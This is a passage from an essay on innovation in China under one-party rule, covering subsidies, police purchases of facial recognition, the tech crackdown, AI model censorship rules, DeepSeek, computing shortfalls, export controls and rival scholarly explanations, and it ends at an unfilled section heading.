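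Another benefit is spillovers, meaning gains to people outside the subsidised firms. Battery makers' knowledge helps companies that make drones or store electricity for the power grid. The extra ships lowered the cost of sea freight, which Barwick and colleagues estimate raised China's trade by $144 billion a year. The subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a country gains only a fraction of the value of its additional trade. Many of the gains from cheap ships and cars also go to foreigners, and so do not raise Chinese productivity.

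A price war can also hide technical progress. Researchers often measure a firm's productivity by comparing its sales revenue with its inputs. If a carmaker improves its cars but has to cut prices by 10 per cent, it may look less productive even though its customers get better cars for less money.

The government also had military reasons. Thirteen state-owned yards build both warships and merchant ships, and their output of both rose severalfold between 2006 and 2013, though the data on warships are limited. The security argument for making chips domestically became much stronger after 2019. A factory that makes expensive, second-rate chips may be a poor investment while China can buy better ones from Taiwan, but it is very valuable if a foreign government stops the supply. Productivity estimates do not include the value of this protection.

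However, the policy helped to bring about the restrictions it protects against. Lee recounts that the United States tightened its trade and export rules partly in response to Made in China 2025. Without the programme's public targets for replacing foreign suppliers, China might have been able to buy the best chips and machines for longer, although its military growth would probably have led to some restrictions anyway.

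## AI in China: state demand, political control and private firms

China's chip factories are years behind the world's best, but its leading AI models are only months behind. Private companies build most of these models. The Chinese state has been a big customer for AI, but it censors what the models can say and has punished some of the country's most successful founders. The industry therefore offers evidence on how an autocratic government can both help and harm innovation.

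### Facial recognition and unrest

Local police forces were early buyers of AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how police orders affected makers of facial-recognition software. They collected records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events in the news. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts for orders placed with 7,837 facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured innovation by counting the new programs and major upgrades that companies must register with a ministry.

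When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police orders for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Orders had been only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrumental variable. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local thunder or rain helps predict whether a city will have protests too, and thunder is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. The effect estimated with this method was nearly twice as large.

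The software also seems to have reduced later unrest. Weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police's stock of facial recognition was one standard deviation larger, and about half as much effect where they had also bought cameras to go with it. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just due to well-run cities buying more technology. However, the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and some versions of it narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

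Beraja and colleagues then studied firms that won politically motivated police contracts, which they define as contracts from prefectures with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm released about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The commercial estimate is about four when the researchers use unrest predicted from the weather, and SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a summary of the 2021 working paper, also gives about four. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase because hardly any of them exported. A likely reason is that police work gave the firms money and huge amounts of video, and they could reuse what they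 learned in other products.

A count of programs is a poor measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of these programs as small inventions. The firms that won police contracts may also have been unusual. They released about 5.5 more commercial programs than firms that won contracts from other government bodies in the same places. The difference fell to about two after the researchers controlled for firm and contract size, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Some of this drop is expected, though, because a large contract is one way a customer helps a firm.

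Contracts from police in prefectures with little unrest led to almost as much commercial software as contracts from police in prefectures with more, so the firms benefited from having a rich customer with a lot of data, whatever its motive. Beraja and colleagues point out that American military research also led to commercial technology, including the internet. A democratic government can also buy facial recognition, but courts and privacy laws usually limit how much video of its citizens it can give to a company. The study covered only Chinese firms, so it can't show whether they would have innovated more or less under a different government.

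### A technology that serves the ruler

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block innovations that could threaten their power. Facial recognition instead made the Chinese Communist Party harder to challenge, so local officials had a strong reason to buy it. Innovation and autocracy can strengthen each other in this way only if a technology helps the ruler keep control and government purchases lead to products that other customers want. Few technologies meet both conditions. Riot shields fail the second because they have almost no commercial use, and an uncensored social network fails the first because it helps the ruler's opponents organise.

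Large language models, which generate text and computer code, fit the theory less well. Officials can use them to sort through online posts, but people also ask them millions of private questions that no censor has read in advance. The models are trained mostly on text, much of it from foreign websites, so police video is of little use for training them. The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study is best read as a history of the AI industry before then.

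The best-known facial-recognition companies, such as SenseTime and Megvii, did not become the leaders in language models, though some of their people did well in the field. Yan Junjie, a former SenseTime executive, founded the model developer MiniMax. Working for the police also led to sanctions from abroad. In 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to SenseTime, Megvii and other companies because of their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

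### The action against technology companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock-market flotation of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Ant had been about to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues write that he was in detention, though the government never confirmed this.

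In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position. In July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, days after it sold shares in New York. That month the government also banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of a large industry.

Some of these measures had ordinary reasons. Alibaba had forced merchants to sell only on its own sites, and European and American authorities were also pursuing large technology companies. But the European Commission took almost seven years to investigate Google's shopping service, and Google could then contest the fine in court for another seven. Chinese regulators finished their investigation of Alibaba in less than four months, and the company then thanked them. An investor could not have predicted the ban on tutoring from any published law.

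Alibaba's shares in New York lost about 80 per cent of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. The data company IT Juzi counted about 51,000 new Chinese start-ups in 2018 and only about 1,200 in 2023. The true fall was smaller, because the database often adds companies some time after they start and so undercounts recent years. Venture capital investment reached a record in 2021, as investors moved from consumer apps to chips and other industries that the government favoured, and fell only afterwards. By then China also had long Covid lockdowns and a property slump, and venture capital was falling in the rest of the world too. The crackdown on technology firms probably reduced investment, but these totals cannot show by how much.

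The crackdown on technology firms came at a bad time for AI. Alibaba, Tencent and their peers had the money and engineers to build large models, but they were cutting costs just as American companies were preparing to spend far more. Chinese leaders later changed their tone. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma, and a law to promote the private sector took effect that May. The law promises equal treatment and protection of property, but the party still controls the courts that apply it.

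### Content rules for language models

Since August 2023, companies that offer a language model to the Chinese public have had to make it uphold "core socialist values", and most have to pass a security assessment first. An earlier draft of the rules would have made them guarantee that their training data were true. The final version is milder and exempts research and models that the public cannot use.

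Under a technical standard from 2024, companies need to test a model with at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so the standard also limits excessive caution.

The approval process caused some delay. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, nine months after ChatGPT came out.

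There is little sign that censorship makes Chinese models worse at mathematics. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The model's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests hardly changed. If censorship had seriously impaired the model, removing it might have raised those scores. However, censorship could have had a bigger effect earlier, through the choice of training data.

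Censorship can have side effects on tasks unrelated to politics. The security firm CrowdStrike asked R1 to write computer code and found serious flaws in 19 per cent of the results. When the request included an irrelevant but politically sensitive detail, such as a customer in Tibet, the share rose to up to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike could only speculate about the cause, and other models may behave differently.

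Censorship may do the most harm in subjects that AI companies rarely test. A Chinese official who asks a model why an earlier policy failed is likely to get the approved answer. This could make the government slower to notice its own mistakes, which was Popper's main concern, even though the model's mathematics score would not fall. Foreign users can avoid some of the problem by downloading a model and retraining it, as Perplexity did.

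### DeepSeek and open-weight models

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1. On several mathematics and coding tests, the model performed about as well as one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than expected.

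Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded, which used AI to trade shares. No ministry had chosen DeepSeek as a national champion. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States banned their sale to China. Liang said the venture capitalists he approached wanted quicker returns than research could promise. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, he could go ahead because he did not need approval from the venture capitalists or the state.

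DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. The figure has often misled people because it excludes staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. According to *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, the investor Kai-Fu Lee attributes the company's efficiency to its origins in trading, where engineers learn to get the most out of their hardware. Lee also says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited to ask DeepSeek's young engineers for advice about a bottleneck in Nvidia's chips.

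The state helped DeepSeek, but mostly indirectly. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China, mainly at public universities. Some of its competitors were closer to the state. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and took money from city governments. Alibaba, by contrast, paid for its Qwen models with profits from its other businesses.

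All these companies relied on foreign research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all language models. DeepSeek's first model largely followed the design of Llama, a model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek then made important improvements, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a cheaper method of training it to reason. It published these too, and foreign developers adopted them. Its researchers gained a reputation by sharing their results freely, as the scholars in Mokyr's Republic of Letters did.

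Chinese companies also obtained help that Americans did not intend to give. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three sources: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and answers from American models. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can transfer some of the other model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. Parekh reports that the American government and AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026.

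DeepSeek and most of its Chinese competitors have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This attracts foreign customers who would not send their data to China, and the developer does not need enough chips to serve every user. By late 2026 the best open-weight models in the world were Chinese. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Chinese models lead this category partly because the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. Those closed models are still some months ahead. One commentator, Parekh, estimates the lead at three to six months and thinks it is stretching to nine.

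### The computing gap

The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. Huawei built it at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where energy is abundant. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat, and therefore how much electricity, the buildings could handle. Blurred fans in one image showed that the machines were running.

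Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from Huawei's chip sales, that the Horinger data centre runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing capacity of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so the site's total capacity equals about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The figure for Horinger could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the highest estimate is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028.

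China does not have enough chips to make up for its smaller data centres by building more of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's tightest constraint at present is the supply of fast memory, which the United States also restricts. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more of this memory by 2028, after which the lower performance of each chip will become the bigger problem.

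Chinese companies make up for part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), on the Russian site ServerNews, cites the *South China Morning Post* and puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them and said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, replies began after a median of about a quarter of a second. The average request was as long as a novel, but DeepSeek had already stored the results of processing most of that text, so there was less left to process.

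Training a new model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without errors. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. But some developers have apparently trained models without them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

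### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. 荣 explains that the controls would cover a model if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. This would exempt DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can already download.

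Future releases are less certain. The commerce ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports, but the government can still refuse to grant them. AsiaOne reports that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. If the government used these powers widely, it would weaken the open publication that helped Chinese companies catch up.

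The Chinese government has already forced the reversal of one AI company's sale to a foreign buyer. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and ordered the two companies to undo the deal in April 2026. By August, Manus was independent again. Democracies also block foreign takeovers on security grounds, and the United States forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of its American business, but Manus had already left China when the ministries intervened. Would-be founders of AI companies in China now know that moving abroad may not be enough to let them sell their companies.

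### American controls or Chinese politics?

Chinese executives usually blame chips for the American lead. In 2024 Liang said that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American companies had far more computing power to spend on research, while his own team needed most of its computing power to serve customers. These executives know the industry well, but they can safely criticise Washington, while criticising the party carries some risk. They would therefore blame export controls in interviews even if politics at home did just as much harm.

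Chinese companies smuggle in Nvidia chips and rent others abroad despite the expense and legal risk, so the shortage must be a real handicap. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

However, export controls cannot fully explain why Chinese models have lagged behind American ones. Most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Chinese models then narrowed the gap while the controls tightened, perhaps because chips bought earlier and rented chips softened the effect.

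The political system cannot be the whole explanation either. Companies in France, Japan and South Korea can buy Nvidia's best chips and face less government censorship than Chinese companies do, yet none has caught up with the leading Chinese developers. The United States has unusually large technology companies and deep capital markets, and it attracts researchers from around the world, including China. Comparing China only with the United States therefore makes autocracy look more harmful to AI than a comparison with most democracies would.

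Export controls and investors' fear of the government are also hard to separate as causes because their effects interact. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 units of computing and enough money for 150. Without export controls, it could get chips for 400 units but could still afford only 150. If investors also did not fear the government, it could raise enough money for all 400.

| Order of changes | After the first change | After both changes |
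|---|---|---|
| End the export controls, then the investors' fear | 150 | 400 |
| End the investors' fear, then the export controls | 100 | 400 |

The controls seem to account for 50 of the missing 300 units in the first row and for all 300 in the second. Both answers are correct, so even perfect data would not give a single figure for each cause.

The controls are partly a response to Chinese politics, because American officials worry that the party can direct private companies to help the army. A democratic China might still have alarmed the United States. The United States put heavy pressure on chipmakers in Japan, a democracy, in the 1980s, but it never cut Japan off from advanced technology.

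If China could buy advanced chips freely under the same government, and its models then caught up within a year or two, that would show that export controls had been the main obstacle. The United States has partly allowed this by permitting H200 sales. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese buyers may use those chips only inside China, while the Chinese government has told companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Under both rules, a Chinese company can't use an H200 anywhere. The government wants to create customers for Huawei, which may benefit China in time, but its policy is causing some of the current chip shortage.

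## How innovative China is now, and whether autocracy is the reason

China leads the world in electric cars but trails in AI and advanced chips. Its overall standing in technology depends on the measure. Chinese scientists now publish almost three times as many highly cited papers as American scientists, yet China's productivity seems to have grown slowly since the 2008 financial crisis.

### Research spending and cited papers

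The OECD (2026) estimates that China's research spending reached 102 per cent of America's in 2024. Hourihan, in *It's Official*, gives the totals as $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for America. These figures assume that 3.5 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar does in the United States. At 4 yuan to the dollar, China's spending is only 90 to 95 per cent of America's, and at market exchange rates it is about half. Statisticians designed the price adjustment for whole economies rather than for research. A Chinese laboratory pays Chinese wages but world prices for an imported microscope, so the true ratio probably lies between the market-rate and price-adjusted figures. Companies account for more than three-quarters of the Chinese total, according to a Nikkei report carried by Tencent News (2026), and they now outspend American companies.

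From 2022 to 2024 Chinese researchers published an average of 84,392 papers a year that ranked among the world's 10 per cent most cited, compared with 29,911 by American researchers. *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* reports these figures, which come from Japan's science policy institute. China is strongest in materials science, chemistry and engineering, while the United States does relatively well in medicine and biology.

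Many of the citations to Chinese papers come from other Chinese researchers. JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) puts the domestic share of citations to China's top papers at 67 per cent, up from 41 per cent ten years earlier. The American share fell from 33 to 23 per cent. Large countries are bound to cite themselves more, so *Paper tiger* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) compares each country's domestic share with its share of the world's papers. Between 2000 and 2021, Chinese researchers wrote about 15 per cent of all papers but supplied 57 per cent of the citations to China's articles in leading journals, an excess of 42 percentage points, compared with 16 for the United States. Correcting for this moves China from second to fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

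That ranking probably understates China's position today, because it covers the whole period from 2000 to 2021, when China's share of articles in leading journals rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Some home citations are also deserved, because Chinese laboratories that lead a field will build on one another's work. This can't explain all of them, since China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields that Qiu and colleagues studied but published the most in only 7. Two-fifths of China's top papers get at least 80 per cent of their citations from within China, but excluding them still leaves about 44,000 a year, well above the American total.

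The Australian Strategic Policy Institute uses highly cited papers to track research in 74 technologies. In its 2026 update, China leads in 69 of them, three more than a year earlier. Because the tracker relies on citations, it has the same problem with researchers citing papers from their own country. It also measures research rather than products. One of the three new Chinese leads is in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, but the best Chinese language models are still months behind the best American ones. The tracker also places Iran ahead of the United States in research on biofuels and smart materials.

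### Patents at home and abroad

China's patent office received 1.8 million applications in 2024, more than three times as many as the US office, according to *Patents highlights* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. For years local governments in China paid people to file, often covering the fees and adding a bonus. In 2022 the national patent office ordered them to reduce these payments every year and end them by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

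Chinese governments still tie other rewards to patents, including tax breaks and preference in public purchasing, according to a law journal article by Guan. Companies that qualify as high-technology enterprises pay 15 per cent tax on their profits instead of 25, and owning patents helps them qualify. Even in 2025, "irregular" applications, which include ones for inventions that are not genuine, made up about a tenth of all filings, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). Officials granted 16 per cent fewer patents in 2025 than in 2024. The drop was steepest for utility models, a cheaper kind of patent that used to require little examination. Chinese innovation can hardly have shrunk by a sixth in one year, so the fall illustrates how far patent counts depend on the rules.

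International patent applications are a better measure of innovation than domestic ones because they cost more and a company usually files them only if it hopes to sell abroad. Chinese applicants filed 73,718 in 2025, compared with 52,617 from the United States and 47,922 from Japan, WIPO reports. Huawei filed more than any other company. China does not lead on stricter measures. It ranked third at the European Patent Office in 2025, and Japan still has the most inventions with patent applications in at least two countries or regions.

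China also has about four times as many people as the United States, which makes a large difference to the comparison.

| Measure | China's total relative to America's | China's figure per person relative to America's |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers, 2022–2024 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| International patent applications, 2025 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Research spending adjusted for prices, 2024 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Research spending at exchange rates, 2024 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

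National totals matter for military and industrial power, since a large country can compete in more fields at once. But figures per person are a fairer measure of how well a political system encourages innovation. If Chinese inventors filed international patent applications at South Korea's rate per person, they would file about 680,000 a year, more than twice the current world total.

### Slow productivity growth

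China looks weakest on total factor productivity. Loren Brandt and colleagues estimated for the World Bank in 2020 that it grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the financial crisis, but by only 0.7 per cent a year between 2009 and 2018. Productivity growth also slowed in most rich countries after the crisis, but China had much more room to catch up.

More recent years are hard to judge because economists disagree about how fast output has grown. The Chinese government reported growth of 5 per cent for 2024, while Rhodium Group put it at 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. If capital grew by 6 per cent, labour did not grow, and half of income goes to capital, then capital accounts for 3 percentage points of growth. Productivity would then have risen by 2 per cent on the government's figure and fallen slightly on Rhodium's.

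China's papers and electric cars can be important even though its productivity is growing slowly. Carmakers and laboratories are a small part of the economy, and China has also invested heavily in empty flats and little-used roads. The movement of people from farms to factories adds less to productivity growth than it used to. China may therefore have become better at innovation while getting less out of the rest of its economy.

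### Smart authoritarianism

The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues in her book *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) that China's leaders escaped the choice between control and growth, which Samuel Huntington called the "king's dilemma". She calls their solution "smart authoritarianism" (Lind 2025, *How China achieved innovation without freedom*). The Communist Party replaced much of its open violence with surveillance and selective punishment. It also invested in universities, let private companies grow and allowed scientists to travel. Censors often slow access to unwelcome material or bury it under other content instead of banning it. Lind told Hendrix (2026, *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*) that Chinese leaders borrowed much of this approach from Singapore, whose leader Lee Kuan Yew visited several times to advise them.

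Lind relies mainly on China's results as evidence. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, overtaking Germany, Japan and France. One Chinese company, DJI, makes more than 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones. Lind answers the objection that China invented few of these technologies by arguing that making a product better or cheaper is innovation too. These examples refute the claim that an autocracy cannot innovate at the frontier, though imperial Germany was already a counterexample. Lind does not claim that autocracies innovate better than democracies.

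In *The Perfect Dictatorship*, a review of the book, Bequelin (2026) doubts that autocracy explains much of China's success. He gives more credit to the size of its market, its entrepreneurs overseas and the luck of becoming a cheap exporter just as world trade was expanding. He adds that South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore modernised in similar ways under quite different governments. He thinks autocracy may have helped most by keeping labour cheap, because the state denied rural migrants equal rights in the cities and prevented a labour movement. Cheap labour helps a country assemble other people's products, but helps much less with research. He also questions whether repression in China is mild, given the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

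Lind's theory is also hard to test. She says the party knowingly gave up some growth to keep control when it cracked down on technology companies in 2020, and that it later relaxed. In The Wire China, she compares this to a sailor constantly adjusting the sails. But if both tightening and loosening are signs of smart authoritarianism, almost any policy fits the theory. Her remarks about information are easier to check. She says the system works only if leaders hear the truth, and she has heard that the party's confidential internal reports, once blunt, are becoming flattering.

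### Private companies and Hong Kong

Yasheng Huang, who compiled the database of historical Chinese inventions, credits private business with China's modern growth. In *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008), he showed that about 10 million of China's 12 million rural enterprises in 1985 were private, although foreign economists had often described rural enterprises as a successful form of public ownership. If private business drove China's early boom, the boom was less unusual than it looked.

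China's courts could not protect these businesses from the party, and its state banks preferred state companies. Huang says private firms still grew large because of Hong Kong, which kept British-style courts and open financial markets. His 2023 Project Syndicate essay, *How to Kill Chinese Dynamism*, opens with Graham's account of Russia, where good technology failed for lack of entrepreneurs. It argues that China's success would never have happened without Hong Kong as an "escape valve". For example, the computer maker Lenovo began at a state research institute in Beijing but expanded through a Hong Kong company and sold shares there in 1994. BYD and Tencent later raised money there too.

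Market size alone doesn't explain the success of Chinese companies, because China had nearly a billion people when Mao died but very few successful ones. Hong Kong's legal system may have helped, but it may not have been essential, because South Korea and Taiwan built strong firms without an outside legal system like it.

Huang's warning about tighter control has mixed support so far. In 2020 the Chinese government imposed a national security law on Hong Kong and began acting against technology companies, and the number of new start-ups fell. But Hong Kong's stock exchange recovered and ranked first in the world for new listings in 2025, and the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares there in January 2026. Hong Kong's financial markets have survived the loss of political freedom for now. A harder test would be whether its courts could protect a founder whom the party had turned against.

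### Acemoglu's forecast

In 2022, when Xi Jinping secured a third term as party leader, Daron Acemoglu argued in Project Syndicate that top-down control was already holding China back. He wrote that research quality was improving only slowly, that China lagged in AI and that companies cared more about pleasing officials than about innovating. He expected worse mistakes from a leader surrounded by "yes-men".

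The claim about research looks weaker now than when it was made. China's count of highly cited papers rose by roughly 15 per cent between the last two sets of Japanese figures. Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao found that China produced over 35 per cent of the papers in top journals in 2022, against about 25 per cent for the United States (cited in Ostertag 2026, *Fact of the Week*). Editors and referees from many countries choose these papers, so this measure is less affected by Chinese researchers citing each other. Acemoglu was right that China was behind in AI, but the gap has since narrowed to months. Chinese companies also kept increasing their research spending, which rose by 13 per cent in 2024.

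Acemoglu's main example of a political mistake was the "zero-Covid" policy of lockdowns. The government kept the policy long after vaccines were available. It dropped the policy following street protests, less than two months after his article appeared, and did so too abruptly for hospitals to prepare. The episode supports his view that nobody could easily correct Xi, but it also shows that an unelected government can reverse course.

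Daron Acemoglu's strongest evidence is his finding, with David Yang and Jie Zhou, that Chinese professors choose research topics to please the deans and department heads who control their careers. A rising number of papers does not contradict this, because nobody can count the discoveries those professors might have made elsewhere.

Acemoglu has since softened his tone. When he won the Nobel prize in October 2024, he told reporters that China's investment in AI and electric cars posed "a bit of a challenge" to his argument, but he still expected authoritarian governments to find it harder to sustain innovation in the long run.

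### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who spent several years in China, draws a different contrast in *Breakneck* (2025), between China as an engineering state, which tries to solve most problems by building, and the United States as a lawyerly society, which is good at stopping things. In 2002 all nine members of the Communist Party's top committee had trained as engineers. Wang describes cycling through Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, and finding better roads and bridges than in much of America. He also stresses the practical knowledge that workers gain by making things. Engineers and suppliers in Shenzhen who have made millions of phones can quickly switch to making drones or batteries.

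Wang gives equal attention to the harm done when engineers treat people as material. Song Jian, a missile scientist, supplied the population forecasts behind the one-child policy, which led to forced abortions and sterilisations and left China with too few young people. The mistake took decades to become obvious, as a fault in a missile would not, and the party did not abandon the policy until 2015.

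Democracies can also be engineering states, so the contrast between engineers and lawyers differs from the one between autocracy and democracy. Wang says the United States was an engineering state when it built its railways, its motorways and Apollo. France, also a democracy, built most of its nuclear power stations within about fifteen years. Leaders' education doesn't explain much either. By 2012 only two of the seven men on China's top committee had studied engineering, yet Chinese industry continued to advance. A large supply of ordinary engineers seems more important. China trains more doctoral students in science and engineering than any other country, but an elected government could also fund such training.

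### The spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents things. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that countries gain most from technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity and computers. The benefits arrive slowly and go to the country that adopts the technology most widely. For example, Germany led in chemical research before 1914, but Ding argues that the United States overtook other powers because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and introduced better machinery in many industries.

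Ding calculated from Global Innovation Index figures that China ranked about 14th on average for its capacity to innovate but only about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. He believes Western observers therefore overestimate China, as they once overestimated the Soviet Union. His theory explains how a country can lead in cited papers and still have slow productivity growth.

China is nevertheless very quick to adopt some technologies, including electric cars. In 2024 its factories also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Ding is concerned with the small firms, hospitals and farms outside the leading cities and industries, where slow adoption would show up in productivity figures. But wasted investment also lowers those figures, so they are only indirect evidence of slow diffusion. We can also learn little about autocracy itself from his explanation, since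 democracies differ widely in how fast they adopt new technology.

### Causes that do not depend on autocracy

China's market, engineers, access to foreign technology and competing provinces could account for much of what these writers describe, though none was enough alone. Mao's China had the people and the provinces but few markets or foreign investors. India, a democracy, has as many people as China and many engineers, but it spends less than 1 per cent of its output on research, compared with about 2.7 per cent in China. Israel is also a democracy and spends 6.8 per cent, so democracy does not prevent higher spending.

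Democracies import foreign technology too, and China could use what it imported only because it had trained enough engineers. Chinese provinces compete for factories much as American states do. The railways and electric cars suggest that autocracy made a clearer difference to how quickly officials could clear land and how long they could subsidise an industry.

China's rise since 1978 shows that a country can innovate a great deal under one-party rule, but not that one-party rule caused the innovation. A freer China with the same market and engineers might have innovated more, or it might have lost years to political conflict.

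### How to tell the explanations apart by 2036

The explanations lead to different expectations for the next ten years.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lind: smart authoritarianism | The party keeps power, relaxes after each crackdown, and China stays near the frontier in many industries | Innovation weakens for years and the party still does not relax |
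| Huang: private firms and outside law | Tighter control leads to fewer new firms and more founders moving abroad | New private firms multiply under tighter control |
| Acemoglu: top-down control | Original research and new industries stagnate, especially in fields that officials favour | China repeatedly opens up new fields that others then follow |
| Wang: the engineering state | China extends its lead in manufacturing and makes more large mistakes in social policy | Factories move abroad and take the practical knowledge with them |
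| Ding: diffusion | Productivity stays weak despite more papers and patents, unless ordinary firms adopt technology faster | Productivity stays weak even though new technology has spread widely |
| Market size, engineers and foreign technology | Innovation changes little when politics does, but slows if the workforce shrinks or access to foreign technology narrows | Innovation rises or falls sharply after a political change alone |

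Researchers should judge Chinese innovation by citations from outside China, sales in markets where Chinese firms get no special help, and productivity across the whole economy. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year or more for a decade while the party tightened its control, Huang and Acemoglu would both have to reconsider their views. If productivity growth stayed near zero while Chinese firms won more foreign customers, Ding's account would look better than Lind's.

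American export controls will make the results harder to interpret, so a change of leader may be better evidence. Xi is 73 and has named no successor. If the next leader treats companies and scientists very differently and their output soon changes, the ruler's choices must matter a great deal. If research and the creation of new firms continue much as before despite the change, China's size and skills will look like the better explanation.

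## Whether the cases are typical: comparisons across countries since 1900

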